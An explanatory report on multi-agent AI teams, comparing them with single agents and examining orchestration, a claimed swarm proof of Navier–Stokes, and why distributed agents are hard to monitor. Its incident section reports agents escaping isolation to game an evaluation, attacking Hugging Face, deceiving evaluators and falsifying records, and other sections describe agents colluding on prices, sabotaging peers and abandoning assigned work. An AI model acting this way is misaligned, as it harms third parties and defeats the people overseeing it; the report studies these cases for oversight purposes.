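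The most striking result came from a game called LP85, which teams of five solved in 65% of their 20 attempts, while solo agents failed in all 64 of theirs. A solo agent's true success rate could still be as high as about 4.6%, but even then, at least one of five agents working separately would succeed only about 21% of the time. Park and colleagues also gave a single agent five times the usual number of actions, and its success rate did not rise above 10% on any level of the game.

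The gains came from only four of the 25 games. The teams never solved the other 21, though they often got further in them. Changing the base model matters far more on this benchmark, where Park and colleagues note that newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily.

Two other tasks show how communication can help. In one, agents wrote a program to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent suggested placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its own version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent read the suggestion and built a version fast enough to use. A third extended it to count contact with the walls. That team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 solo runs and 0.894 for the previous record. The 20 teams of three had the same number of agent-hours as the 60 solo runs. However, these are the scores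 of the best runs and are weak evidence of how a typical run performs.

In the other task, a team of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents had 96 hours to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with 99.4% accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best of four agents working separately and 2,461 for the best known human solution. The separate agents were ahead for about the first hour, before the team had found much worth sharing.

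In all these tasks, agents could measure whether a new idea was better than the old one. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the feedback may not rank partial solutions reliably, a team of two agents beat a single attempt but did no better than two separate attempts.

Park and colleagues show that teams reached results that single agents with the same harness did not, even when the single agents had much more computing. But no experiment can show that a single agent would fail however much computing it had. In principle, one agent with good notes could play each member of a team in turn, starting each turn with a fresh context. On BrowseComp, Moonshot's single agent closed most of the gap to its swarm when its harness merely discarded old history.

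### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers kept equal.

| Study | What they kept equal | Result for teams |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Maximum steps for the whole team | Large gain on financial analysis, large loss on crafting puzzles |
| Dylan and colleagues | Model calls used to improve the prompts | No significant difference |
| Samway and colleagues | Base model and instructions, but not cost | Higher scores at three to seven times the cost |
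| Park and colleagues | Budget of each agent | Higher scores than best-of-N when agents could measure progress |

Park and colleagues tested the effect of the budget on LP85 and one other game by changing only the team's budget. When each of five agents had a full budget, the team beat both five separate agents and a single agent with five times the budget. When the five agents had to share one agent's budget, they did worse than a single agent and never got past the first level of LP85.

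Kim and colleagues' rule is closer to the shared budget, since it gives each agent on a team fewer steps. Some of the teams' losses may come from agents that ran out of steps before they had anything useful to share. But this can't be the whole explanation, because teams gained a great deal on financial analysis under the same rule. That task divides into parts that agents can work on separately, whereas the crafting puzzles mostly don't.

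Their design with agents that never communicate is also a poor test of best-of-N, because it joined the agents' answers together without comparing them or choosing the best one. Its low scores come from attempts with no selection among them, so they aren't evidence that making more attempts is useless.

On a small fixed budget, a single agent is the safer choice unless the task clearly divides into separate parts. With a larger budget, a team is most promising when agents can test their progress as they work. Best-of-N is still worth trying first because it requires no coordination.

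### From ten agents to ten thousand

Most of these experiments used fewer than ten agents. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks, includes results for 1, 10, 30 and 100 agents. Understanding AI reports that the largest improvement came between one and ten agents. After two hours, 100 agents were far ahead of 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. Beyond ten agents, adding more mainly made the work faster. If λ is between 0.5 and 0.7, going from 10 agents to 100 would finish a task three to five times faster but require two to three times as much total work.

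The largest publicly known run had about 10,000 agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that the agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations. OpenAI then put the larger group on Navier–Stokes, and it produced a proof in 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent.

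It is hard to tell how much the number of agents mattered, because nobody tried the problem with a single agent. OpenAI's researchers also did some of the coordination. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with a shared reward, they chose which version of the problem each group worked on, moved agents between problems and passed insights between groups.

Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, gives most of the credit to the unreleased base model. "I wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent," he said, as quoted by Understanding AI. He added that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, but that OpenAI had not tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive. His view deserves some weight because he knows the system and multi-agent work is his field, but without that test it remains a judgement.

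Even if Brown is right about the credit, the swarm could still have made a large practical difference. If Ord's range for λ applied to this model and to a group this large, 10,000 agents would be 100 to 630 times faster than one. A single agent would then need one to six years to do what the swarm did in 88 hours, if it could do it at all. A thousand agents would need 12 to 18 days. Only the rough scale of these figures is informative, because they extrapolate a long way from an estimate for a different model.

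The proof still needs independent confirmation. The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of the statements in the problem's official description. In OpenAI's example, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth external force acts on it, and its speed eventually grows without limit. OpenAI released a 165-page written proof and a version in Lean, software that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Producing the Lean version took another 17 hours. If Lean accepts a proof, errors in the individual steps are unlikely, but mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

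When International Business Times reported on the claim in September, no one had independently verified the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, had not accepted it. According to NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?*, the institute requires a solution to appear in a qualifying publication, stay published for at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute therefore could not recognise the proof before late 2028, even if it is correct.

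## Can agents organise themselves without an appointed orchestrator?

Agents can divide work and share results without an appointed orchestrator, and in some experiments they did better without one. How well this works depends on the task, the size of the team and whether agents gain anything by helping each other.

### The case for and against an orchestrator

The main argument for an orchestrator is that without one, the agents may all do the same thing. If four agents each received the whole assignment for the financial report, all four might start by looking for the same filings. Agents are more prone to this than people, because agents with the same base model and similar prompts tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that came online at once to build a game, 18 of which created a branch of the code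 with the same name. In another experiment, each agent had to make something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could discuss their plans with each other.

An orchestrator also gives the team one place to combine its information. Anthropic tested groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that every agent knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So the models could weigh the evidence, but most groups either didn't share it or didn't act on it. An orchestrator that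 collected every fact before deciding could avoid this, if the workers reported even the facts that seemed unimportant to them.

That proviso is also the main argument against an orchestrator, which has only the information its workers report. *s³* (Jha, Faria and colleagues, 2026) compares this with centrally planned economies, which struggled partly because no planner could gather what the people doing the work knew. Suppose agent C discovers that a company changed its accounting method in 2024. D needs this information before it calculates trends, but will get it only if C reports it and A passes it on. An orchestrator can also become a bottleneck, because every report goes through one agent with a limited context, and workers may have to wait for it.

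### Flat and orchestrated teams of ten

Wang and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 12 tasks, including solving a groundwater problem, formalising a mathematical proof and writing faster code for graphics chips. Agents worked for 12 hours and could have a program score their solutions along the way. All ran on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and a team's score was that of the best submission by any member.

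On 8 of the 12 tasks, the average flat team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, the team scored 79.0 and the best separate agent scored 69.1. The flat teams also developed habits that nobody had assigned. Within the first hour, agents were labelling their forum posts as wins or failures so that others could scan them quickly. On the groundwater problem, after one agent started announcing its experiments before running them, 88% of its teammates did the same.

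To see whether a manager would help, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, an agent that assigned work to the others and collected their reports. The workers never heard from each other. The paper gives results for the groundwater problem, the graph problem and one of the chip problems, but leaves out a fourth task because the scoring program often crashed. On all three reported tasks, the orchestrated teams did worse than both the flat teams and the same number of separate agents. On the groundwater problem, the best of ten orchestrated teams scored 68.4, while the average flat team scored 76.5.

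This experiment both added a manager and removed the forum, so losing the forum may explain much of the gap between orchestrated and flat teams. But agents working separately also had no forum and still beat the orchestrated teams, so the manager itself probably did some harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator being a bottleneck, since workers waited for it and could share findings only through it.

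The result is compatible with the large gain that Kim and colleagues found for orchestrated teams in financial analysis, where the task has separate parts that somebody has to put together. In the three tasks here, any agent can attempt the whole problem and a program picks the best attempt, so an orchestrator has little to combine. The comparison covers only one orchestrator design on one fairly small model.

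### Why the largest flat teams did worse

Teams without a manager could still grow too large. Wang and colleagues tried very large flat teams on four tasks, and scores fell on all four when the teams grew from 64 agents to 100. On two of the tasks, a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working separately.

The likely cause is copying. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Agents also agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. Copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but in a large one it can lead all the agents to the same solution and leave the alternatives unexplored.

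The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to run many small teams that never communicate with each other and keep the best team's result. A simple formula explains why this works. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of N independent attempts is

expected best = mean + a(N) × standard deviation

where a(N) grows slowly with N. It is 0 for one attempt, about 1.54 for ten and about 2.51 for a hundred. On the graph problem, separate agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of a hundred should score about 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92.1. Both options use a hundred agents. A single team of a hundred is only one attempt, so it gains nothing from the variation between attempts and has to rely on a high mean.

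In the experiments, ten teams of ten beat the best of a hundred separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. They also beat one team of a hundred by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. The evidence on very large teams is limited, with only one to five runs at each size. In the teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index showed only new and unread posts, so some of the decline may come from a forum that didn't work well for so many agents.

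### Training a team with one shared reward

The agents in those flat teams had a forum but no extra training in how to use it. To test whether agents could learn to organise themselves, Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies of a small model, with no leader, no roles and no order of turns. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem, could message one or all of its teammates at any time, and chose when to read its messages.

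Every member of a team received the same reward:

reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

Success was 1 if at least one agent got the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeded after using half its token allowance received a reward of 0.875, while a team that failed received 0 however few tokens it used. Messages were not penalised separately, but they used tokens, so needless ones lowered the reward.

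For each problem, eight teams made separate attempts. Training then compared each team with the other seven:

advantage = (team's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training made everything the members of an above-average team had written, including their messages, more likely in future. This rewards an agent for helping a teammate to succeed. It also rewards an agent that contributed nothing to a successful team, but over many comparisons, the rewards and penalties for behaviour that appears equally in good and bad teams should cancel out.

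In one task that required cooperation, each agent received a number that the others couldn't see, and one of them had to submit the complete list in order. After training, teams of four succeeded 93% of the time. Agents trained to imitate successful teams reached 35%, and agents rewarded only for their own answers reached 13%. Many agents in the last group learned to read their teammates' numbers but never send their own, because sending a number helped only the others.

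In the other task, agents searched a branching set of rooms for an exit, which any agent could do alone. Jha and colleagues compared trained teams with the best-of-N baseline, whose agents had received equivalent training on their own. With six agents, the team's success rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the baseline's. Without messages, a four-agent team's success rate fell by 19 points, since the agents tended to search the same branches. Individual rewards worked about as well as shared ones on this task, because a teammate's report of a dead end helps any agent that reads it.

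Jha and colleagues also tested the trained models in teams of up to sixteen without further training. In the number task, they kept their advantage over models trained by other methods in teams of up to twelve, but all the methods struggled at sixteen. At eight agents, the trained teams succeeded more than twenty times as often as the imitators, partly because the imitators by then almost never succeeded. In the search task, large groups nearly always found the exit without communicating, so communication mainly allowed smaller teams to do as well.

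Teams could have chosen a leader if that had helped, but none did in the number task. By the end, about 80% of teams had settled on having each agent announce its number once to everybody.

How far these agents organised themselves is debatable. In the search task, they first learned from scripted examples in which explorers announced their branches and reported dead ends. Without the examples, a trained team of four was no better than four separate agents. The number task had no such examples, but its instructions explained how to send a message to everyone. The models were tiny by current standards (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), both tasks were artificial, and each condition had only one training run. The experiments show that a shared reward can teach agents to exchange information efficiently, but they did not test whether it could teach a large team to run a software project.

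### How Claude agents worked together

Anthropic tried larger projects with much stronger models and no special training for them. In one experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that each searched an assigned part of the code alone found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm therefore found about three times as many flaws per token.

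But the separate agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside it. In the core code alone, the two methods were about equally efficient. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from letting agents choose where to look, and separate agents might have gained the same benefit from a less restrictive assignment. The swarm's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, but the separate agents also found nine that the much larger swarm search missed.

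Tasks with interdependent parts were harder. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. One version of the instructions told them to form teams, another prescribed the types of team, and a third named one agent as chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. The instructions made little difference, but all the games were bad, so it is hard to learn much from the comparison. Agents under the chief executive still had a shared forum, unlike the workers in the orchestrated teams of Wang and colleagues, which may be why this hierarchy did no obvious harm.

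The base model mattered more than the hierarchy. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files, ran into conflicts and abandoned many of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes into the game, but largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and still combined most of their changes.

When agents had no way to agree on rules, their similarity could make a system fail. In one experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity, and those that could not coordinate flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner but all lose if everyone does it, the agents all betrayed each other at the same time, even though they could talk.

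Agents can also coordinate at other people's expense. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market as competing sellers, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They still matched each other's prices to the penny without one, by watching the public listings, so an investigator would have found no orchestrator and no messages.

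Another experiment tested whether agents could tell which of their peers to believe. One agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the lies eventually contradicted the honest reports. When the lies were frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. An orchestrator faces this problem whenever it reads its workers' reports, and in a flat team every agent faces it.

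The most hostile behaviour came from agents with incompatible instructions. Three agents each had to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or were still unsettled after four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after an agent had locked the others out and then let them back in.

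When agents settled a conflict among themselves, the users did not always get what they wanted. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers abandoned the conversions they had been told to make. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. An orchestrator could have noticed the conflicting instructions before work began, but only if all three jobs had gone through it. Agents that work for different owners may not share an orchestrator.

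Anthropic concludes that more intelligent agents do not automatically coordinate well. Its results are more mixed than that suggests, since Mythos 5 did best at pooling facts, spotting lies and reaching truces. The results do support the weaker claim that agents' skill at a task and at working with others can improve at different rates.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of agents organised itself during a test of hacking ability, not an experiment on teamwork. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the test, ExploitGym, and had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. Two staff members from METR,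 an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as intended. On 8 July, one of them started a message board and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages. By the end of 13 July, agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the board. Most of this activity had the common purpose of finding a way to pass tasks that nobody could solve.

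About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the board's founder arrived. It had a much larger budget left, so the founder handed over its notes. The newcomer decided to delegate the work and became a major coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, though its share fell from around 20% to around 5% as other coordinators became busier. Its workers often delegated further. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer. It also made some agents recruiters, who persuaded others to run experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing.

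The agents developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could object to an action. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, a teammate looked at how others had handled a similar case, announced that it would step in, waited for objections and then took over. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other rules were mostly formalities. For example, one agent invited vetoes on a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for them.

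The attack grew out of the same effort to pass the test, because agents were looking for clues about the scoring in Hugging Face's systems. Early on 11 July, an agent gained access to private files there, and hundreds of others soon stopped their other work to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. The early coordinator sent some assignments for the attack, but other agents led it.

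The coordinators directed agents that mostly wanted the same thing already, and most of the agents do not seem to have joined because they were ordered to. METR used AI to label the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were labelled as wanting information about the scoring or access to it, and 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail.

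Refusals were rare. METR describes one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and a few that held back from particular actions. One vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that proposed it complied. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but carried on. A search of the transcripts found no agent that tried to alert a human. The agents also tried to deceive their evaluators.

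At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

METR could not establish why so many agents stopped together, although it suspects that some outside process ended them. It also could not tell how much the coordination helped. Some experiments would have been impossible for a lone agent, and the group reached several milestones that one agent probably could not have reached. But the group never found a general way to pass the impossible tasks during the period under investigation, and some of the coordination may only have distracted it. Just as the large flat teams settled on one solution, hundreds of agents settled on the mistaken belief that OpenAI had put a certain check in place, and they spent days trying to satisfy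 it.

It is also unclear how spontaneous the behaviour was. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover the effect of that training. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which they warn may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was.

### When nobody appoints the coordinator

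OpenAI had not appointed an orchestrator for these agents. Some agents began coordinating the others during the run, and several could do so at once. A rule that applied only to designated orchestrators, such as a requirement to log their instructions, would therefore have covered none of the agents that led the work.

A rule could instead depend on behaviour, such as how many assignments an agent sends and how many other agents act on them. This would have identified the early coordinator within a day or so of its arrival. Stopping that agent might still have achieved little, because even at its most active it sent only about a fifth of the assignments, and others later led the attack without it. Any rule about coordinators would also not cover groups that have none, such as the sellers that kept their prices level just by watching the listings.

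## Why are distributed agent systems hard to monitor?

A rule about agents' behavior works only if someone can observe that behavior. This is difficult in a system of many agents, even when every agent keeps a complete log, and most of the causes don't involve agents trying to hide anything.

### More activity than people can read

If every agent in a group of N messages every other agent once, the total is

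messages = N × (N − 1)

Ten agents produce 90 messages and 1,000 agents produce 999,000. At ten seconds a message, a person could read the 90 in 15 minutes, but the 999,000 would take about 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Real groups send fewer messages than this, because most agents never contact most of the others. The 10,000 or so agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run exchanged 2.7 million messages, less than 3% of what the formula gives. Even so, about 85 people would have had to read around the clock for all of the run's 88 hours to keep up.

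Even if software reads everything and flags only what looks wrong, people may still have many false alarms to check. Suppose the agents take a million actions a day and the software raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless ones. That makes 1,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, checking them is a full-time job for about ten people. If the million actions included ten harmful ones and the software caught nine, reviewers would find one real problem for every 112 alarms. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but the software would usually miss more harmful actions too.

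People are not good at this sort of review. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated outputs, approve repeated requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills they need to judge them. This can happen long before a harmful action gets through, so a company may not notice that its review process has stopped working.

### Tasks that look harmless separately

A worker agent gets instructions for its own task but often little information about the purpose of the whole job. Suppose one agent at a bank looks up where senior staff are travelling, another lists the head offices of the bank's clients, and another notes which clients have cancelled investor meetings. Each request is routine, but together the answers might reveal which client is about to announce a merger, and an agent that summarized them for the wrong reader would leak that information. Reid and colleagues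 warn that information from many agents can combine in ways that no one would anticipate from assessing a single agent.

A monitor that judges each action separately has nothing to flag here, and none of the workers has a reason to refuse. Checking combinations of actions would help, but a million actions contain about 500 billion pairs, so the monitor needs a record of which tasks came from the same goal.

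### Records split between organisations

That record may not exist in any one place. In the earlier example of the financial report, the bank runs agent A, a news service runs B and a start-up runs C. If a revenue figure turns out to be wrong, the bank's log shows only that C supplied it. To find out whether C misread the filing or B sent an outdated one, the bank needs records from the other two companies. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. Each organisation's logs can't be matched with the others' unless the organisations have agreed on how to identify agents and tasks.

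The same division can hide a spreading fault. If malicious instructions pass from agent to agent across several companies, each company may see only a small oddity that wouldn't seem worth investigating by itself, such as an unexpected request to a service or a strangely worded message.

### Messages that drift from readable language

Agents that work together for a long time can settle on abbreviations and conventions that save them effort but mean little to an outsider. Many messages on the board in the Hugging Face incident were long strings of capital letters, code names and private terms. For instance, an agent was "poisoned" if it had seen an answer in a way it thought would disqualify it. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project and learned only on its last visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name.

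The agents had improvised the board from software meant for something else, which probably affected how they wrote, so this is not clean evidence of drift. The words were also mostly English, and investigators could usually work out what they meant with enough context. Reid and colleagues think the problem could become much worse if companies train agents only to perform well, since that would not reward language that people can follow. They also warn that penalising agents for what a monitor finds in their messages could teach them to conceal it.

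### Responsibility spread over many hands

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Reid and colleagues describe an incident there in mid-2025, when four agents were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent, a Claude Sonnet model, created an empty file with the list's name instead of pointing out that there was no list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real and searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist.

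It is hard to say which agent caused this. o3 invented the list, but the belief might not have lasted without the file, and the agents that found the file had some reason to trust it. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of difficulty the "problem of many hands". Better records can fill in missing steps and make a decisive mistake easier to find, but they can't identify one if the harm came from many reasonable actions together.

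Permissions can also obscure responsibility. Suppose an agent that isn't allowed to make payments sends a payment request to one that is, and the second agent treats the request as approved. The log will show an authorised agent making a payment. If several agents share one account, the log may not even show which of them made the payment.

### Behaviour that appears only in interaction

A group of agents can behave unacceptably even when each agent behaves acceptably. Reid and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues, who found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. They were not language models, but Anthropic's simulated sellers behaved similarly. An inspector who examined one of the petrol stations' algorithms might see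 only a program that responded to nearby prices.

In a more deliberate example from the Hugging Face incident, several of the agents that ran risky experiments for the group crashed or ended their own runs as a result. Viewed alone, such a run could look like an ordinary failure, because its purpose becomes clear only from what other agents did with the information it produced.

Testing agents one at a time before release will therefore miss some of what they do together. Testing the whole system is better but takes a lot of work. If each of ten agents can be in any of five states, the group has almost 10 million possible combinations, and the same starting point can lead to different results on different runs.

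### What it took to investigate one incident

The three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

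The investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript. OpenAI provided the credits for free, so a team paying for its own might have used fewer. But the figure excludes the time of the investigators and the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed.

METR calls these AI analysts "often-unreliable". They wrote well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. When an agent in the incident gave a malicious code change an innocent description, the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the analysts had lied to them,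 but were not confident they would have noticed. They also say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help.

The records also had gaps. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate when each one happened. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record, apparently as small tests.

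These were fairly good conditions for an investigation. One company held nearly all the records, including the agents' reasoning, and it twice invited the investigators back to see more. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. The agreed scope still excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether similar incidents had happened before. If the agents had belonged to ten companies, the investigators would have needed this much cooperation from all ten.

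### Who holds the records and who can stop the agents

The answer depends on the governance tier.

| Governance tier | Who holds the records | Who can stop the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | The organisation that deploys them | The same organisation |
| Federated | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared platform for what passes through it | Each organisation can stop its own agents, and the platform can suspend any of them if its rules allow |
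| Open | Each operator for its own agents, if it keeps records | Each operator can stop its own agents, but nobody can stop them all |

Under singular governance, the organisation has the authority it needs but may not have prepared to use it. If it shuts down an orchestrator but not its workers, the workers can carry on unnoticed. Having authority also doesn't ensure that anyone acts in time. OpenAI ran every agent in the Hugging Face incident, but Hugging Face shut out the remaining attackers, five days after the message board started.

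Under federated governance, stopping an agent may not undo what it has done. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The company can switch the agent off, but it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to get out of the deal. The marketplace can compare prices and deals across all participants, which no single company can do, but it cannot see the agents' instructions or reasoning unless its rules require companies to share them.

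In an open environment, it may be impossible to find out whom to ask about an agent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. Shared identifiers might help, but no widely trusted body issues them yet.

Stopping a fault is also harder when many agents depend on the same public tool. A company can disconnect its own agent, but the other agents will keep using the tool, and the tool's operator may not know who they belong to. The operator could switch the tool off for everyone. Reid and colleagues point out that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for an interruption on that scale, and by then the fault may have spread to services that other people run.

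### What developers disclose

Outsiders usually have to rely on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examines 30 widely used agents, including their technical capabilities, autonomy and safety. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30. A safety report on the base model is not a substitute, because the harness and tools determine what the agent can do.

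The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), similarly found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about how developers managed the risks.

Websites also have little information about the agents that visit them. According to the AI Agent Index website, only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a site check where a request came from. The Index found a documented safety framework for only one of the five agents from Chinese companies, though it notes that the others may have unpublished frameworks.

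An agent may also get less supervision in use than its developer's published material describes. The AI Agent Index rates business agents at autonomy level 1 or 2 as designed but at levels 3 to 5 once companies deploy them, with higher levels meaning less human involvement.

The Index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, so a missing document does not prove that a developer did no testing. Some companies may also have disclosed more since the latest edition came out in February 2026. But even full documentation of all 30 agents would not show how they behave together.

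### When orchestration makes oversight easier

An orchestrator can also make a group of agents easier to follow. If each worker receives one brief from the orchestrator, returns one result and contacts nobody else, a group of N agents sends only 2 × (N − 1) messages. For 1,000 agents that is 1,998 messages, compared with 999,000 if every agent sent one message to every other agent. At ten seconds each, one person could read the 1,998 messages in under six hours.

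The orchestrator's log also shows which tasks belong to the same goal, so a reviewer could see that the requests about travel, head offices and cancelled meetings were connected. The orchestrator is a natural place to require human approval for risky steps, and a well-designed one passes a shutdown command on to its workers. Checking its plan could be especially useful. Reid and colleagues cite *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025), a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of the team's failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

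These advantages depend on all the work passing through the orchestrator, so they shrink if workers can message each other or start workers of their own. Briefs and results also don't show how a worker reached its answer, so a misread revenue figure would look like any other figure in the log. To catch it, a reviewer would need the worker's tool calls as well.

Another argument for splitting up work is that people can read messages between agents more easily than the computation inside one model, which consists of numbers. Messages with fixed fields are even easier to check. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on the request in a sentence that omits the departure airport and travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong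 airport. If the chatbot had used a form, the empty fields would have shown that details were missing before the agent booked anything.

A form works only if both sides interpret it the same way. A buyer could read an order for 18 units of coffee on 03-07-2026 as 18 bags on 7 March while the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July, and both companies' logs would contain the same message.

A single agent leaves a readable transcript of its tool calls, and often of its reasoning, in one place. Dividing the work among several agents produces more text but scatters it. The division makes oversight easier mainly when it forces agents to write down steps that a single model would have worked through internally. Even then, Reid and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the strategy it acts on.

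Tomašev and colleagues cite a precedent in Eric Drexler's 2019 model, which treats AI as a collection of task-bounded services. Drexler argued that bounded services are easier to inspect. People can test whether a service does its one job even if they cannot follow the computation inside it. This argument is most convincing when software enforces the limits of the job. For example, an agent whose tools only let it turn insurance claims into structured data is fairly easy to test. Reid and colleagues found companies building customer-facing agents of roughly this kind in mid-2026.

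Many workers in orchestrated systems have much looser limits. With a different brief and tools, agent C could search the web or write code. Tests of how well C extracts figures would reveal little about how it would behave if A gave it one of those jobs.

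## Could general intelligence arise from many limited agents?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI made up of many bounded services could outperform people at every kind of intellectual work, without anyone building one system that does it all. Tomašev and colleagues make a related case for networks of language-model agents. Both cases are strongest if the parts of the system stay different from one another, and progress in general-purpose base models makes that doubtful.

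### Services that build other services

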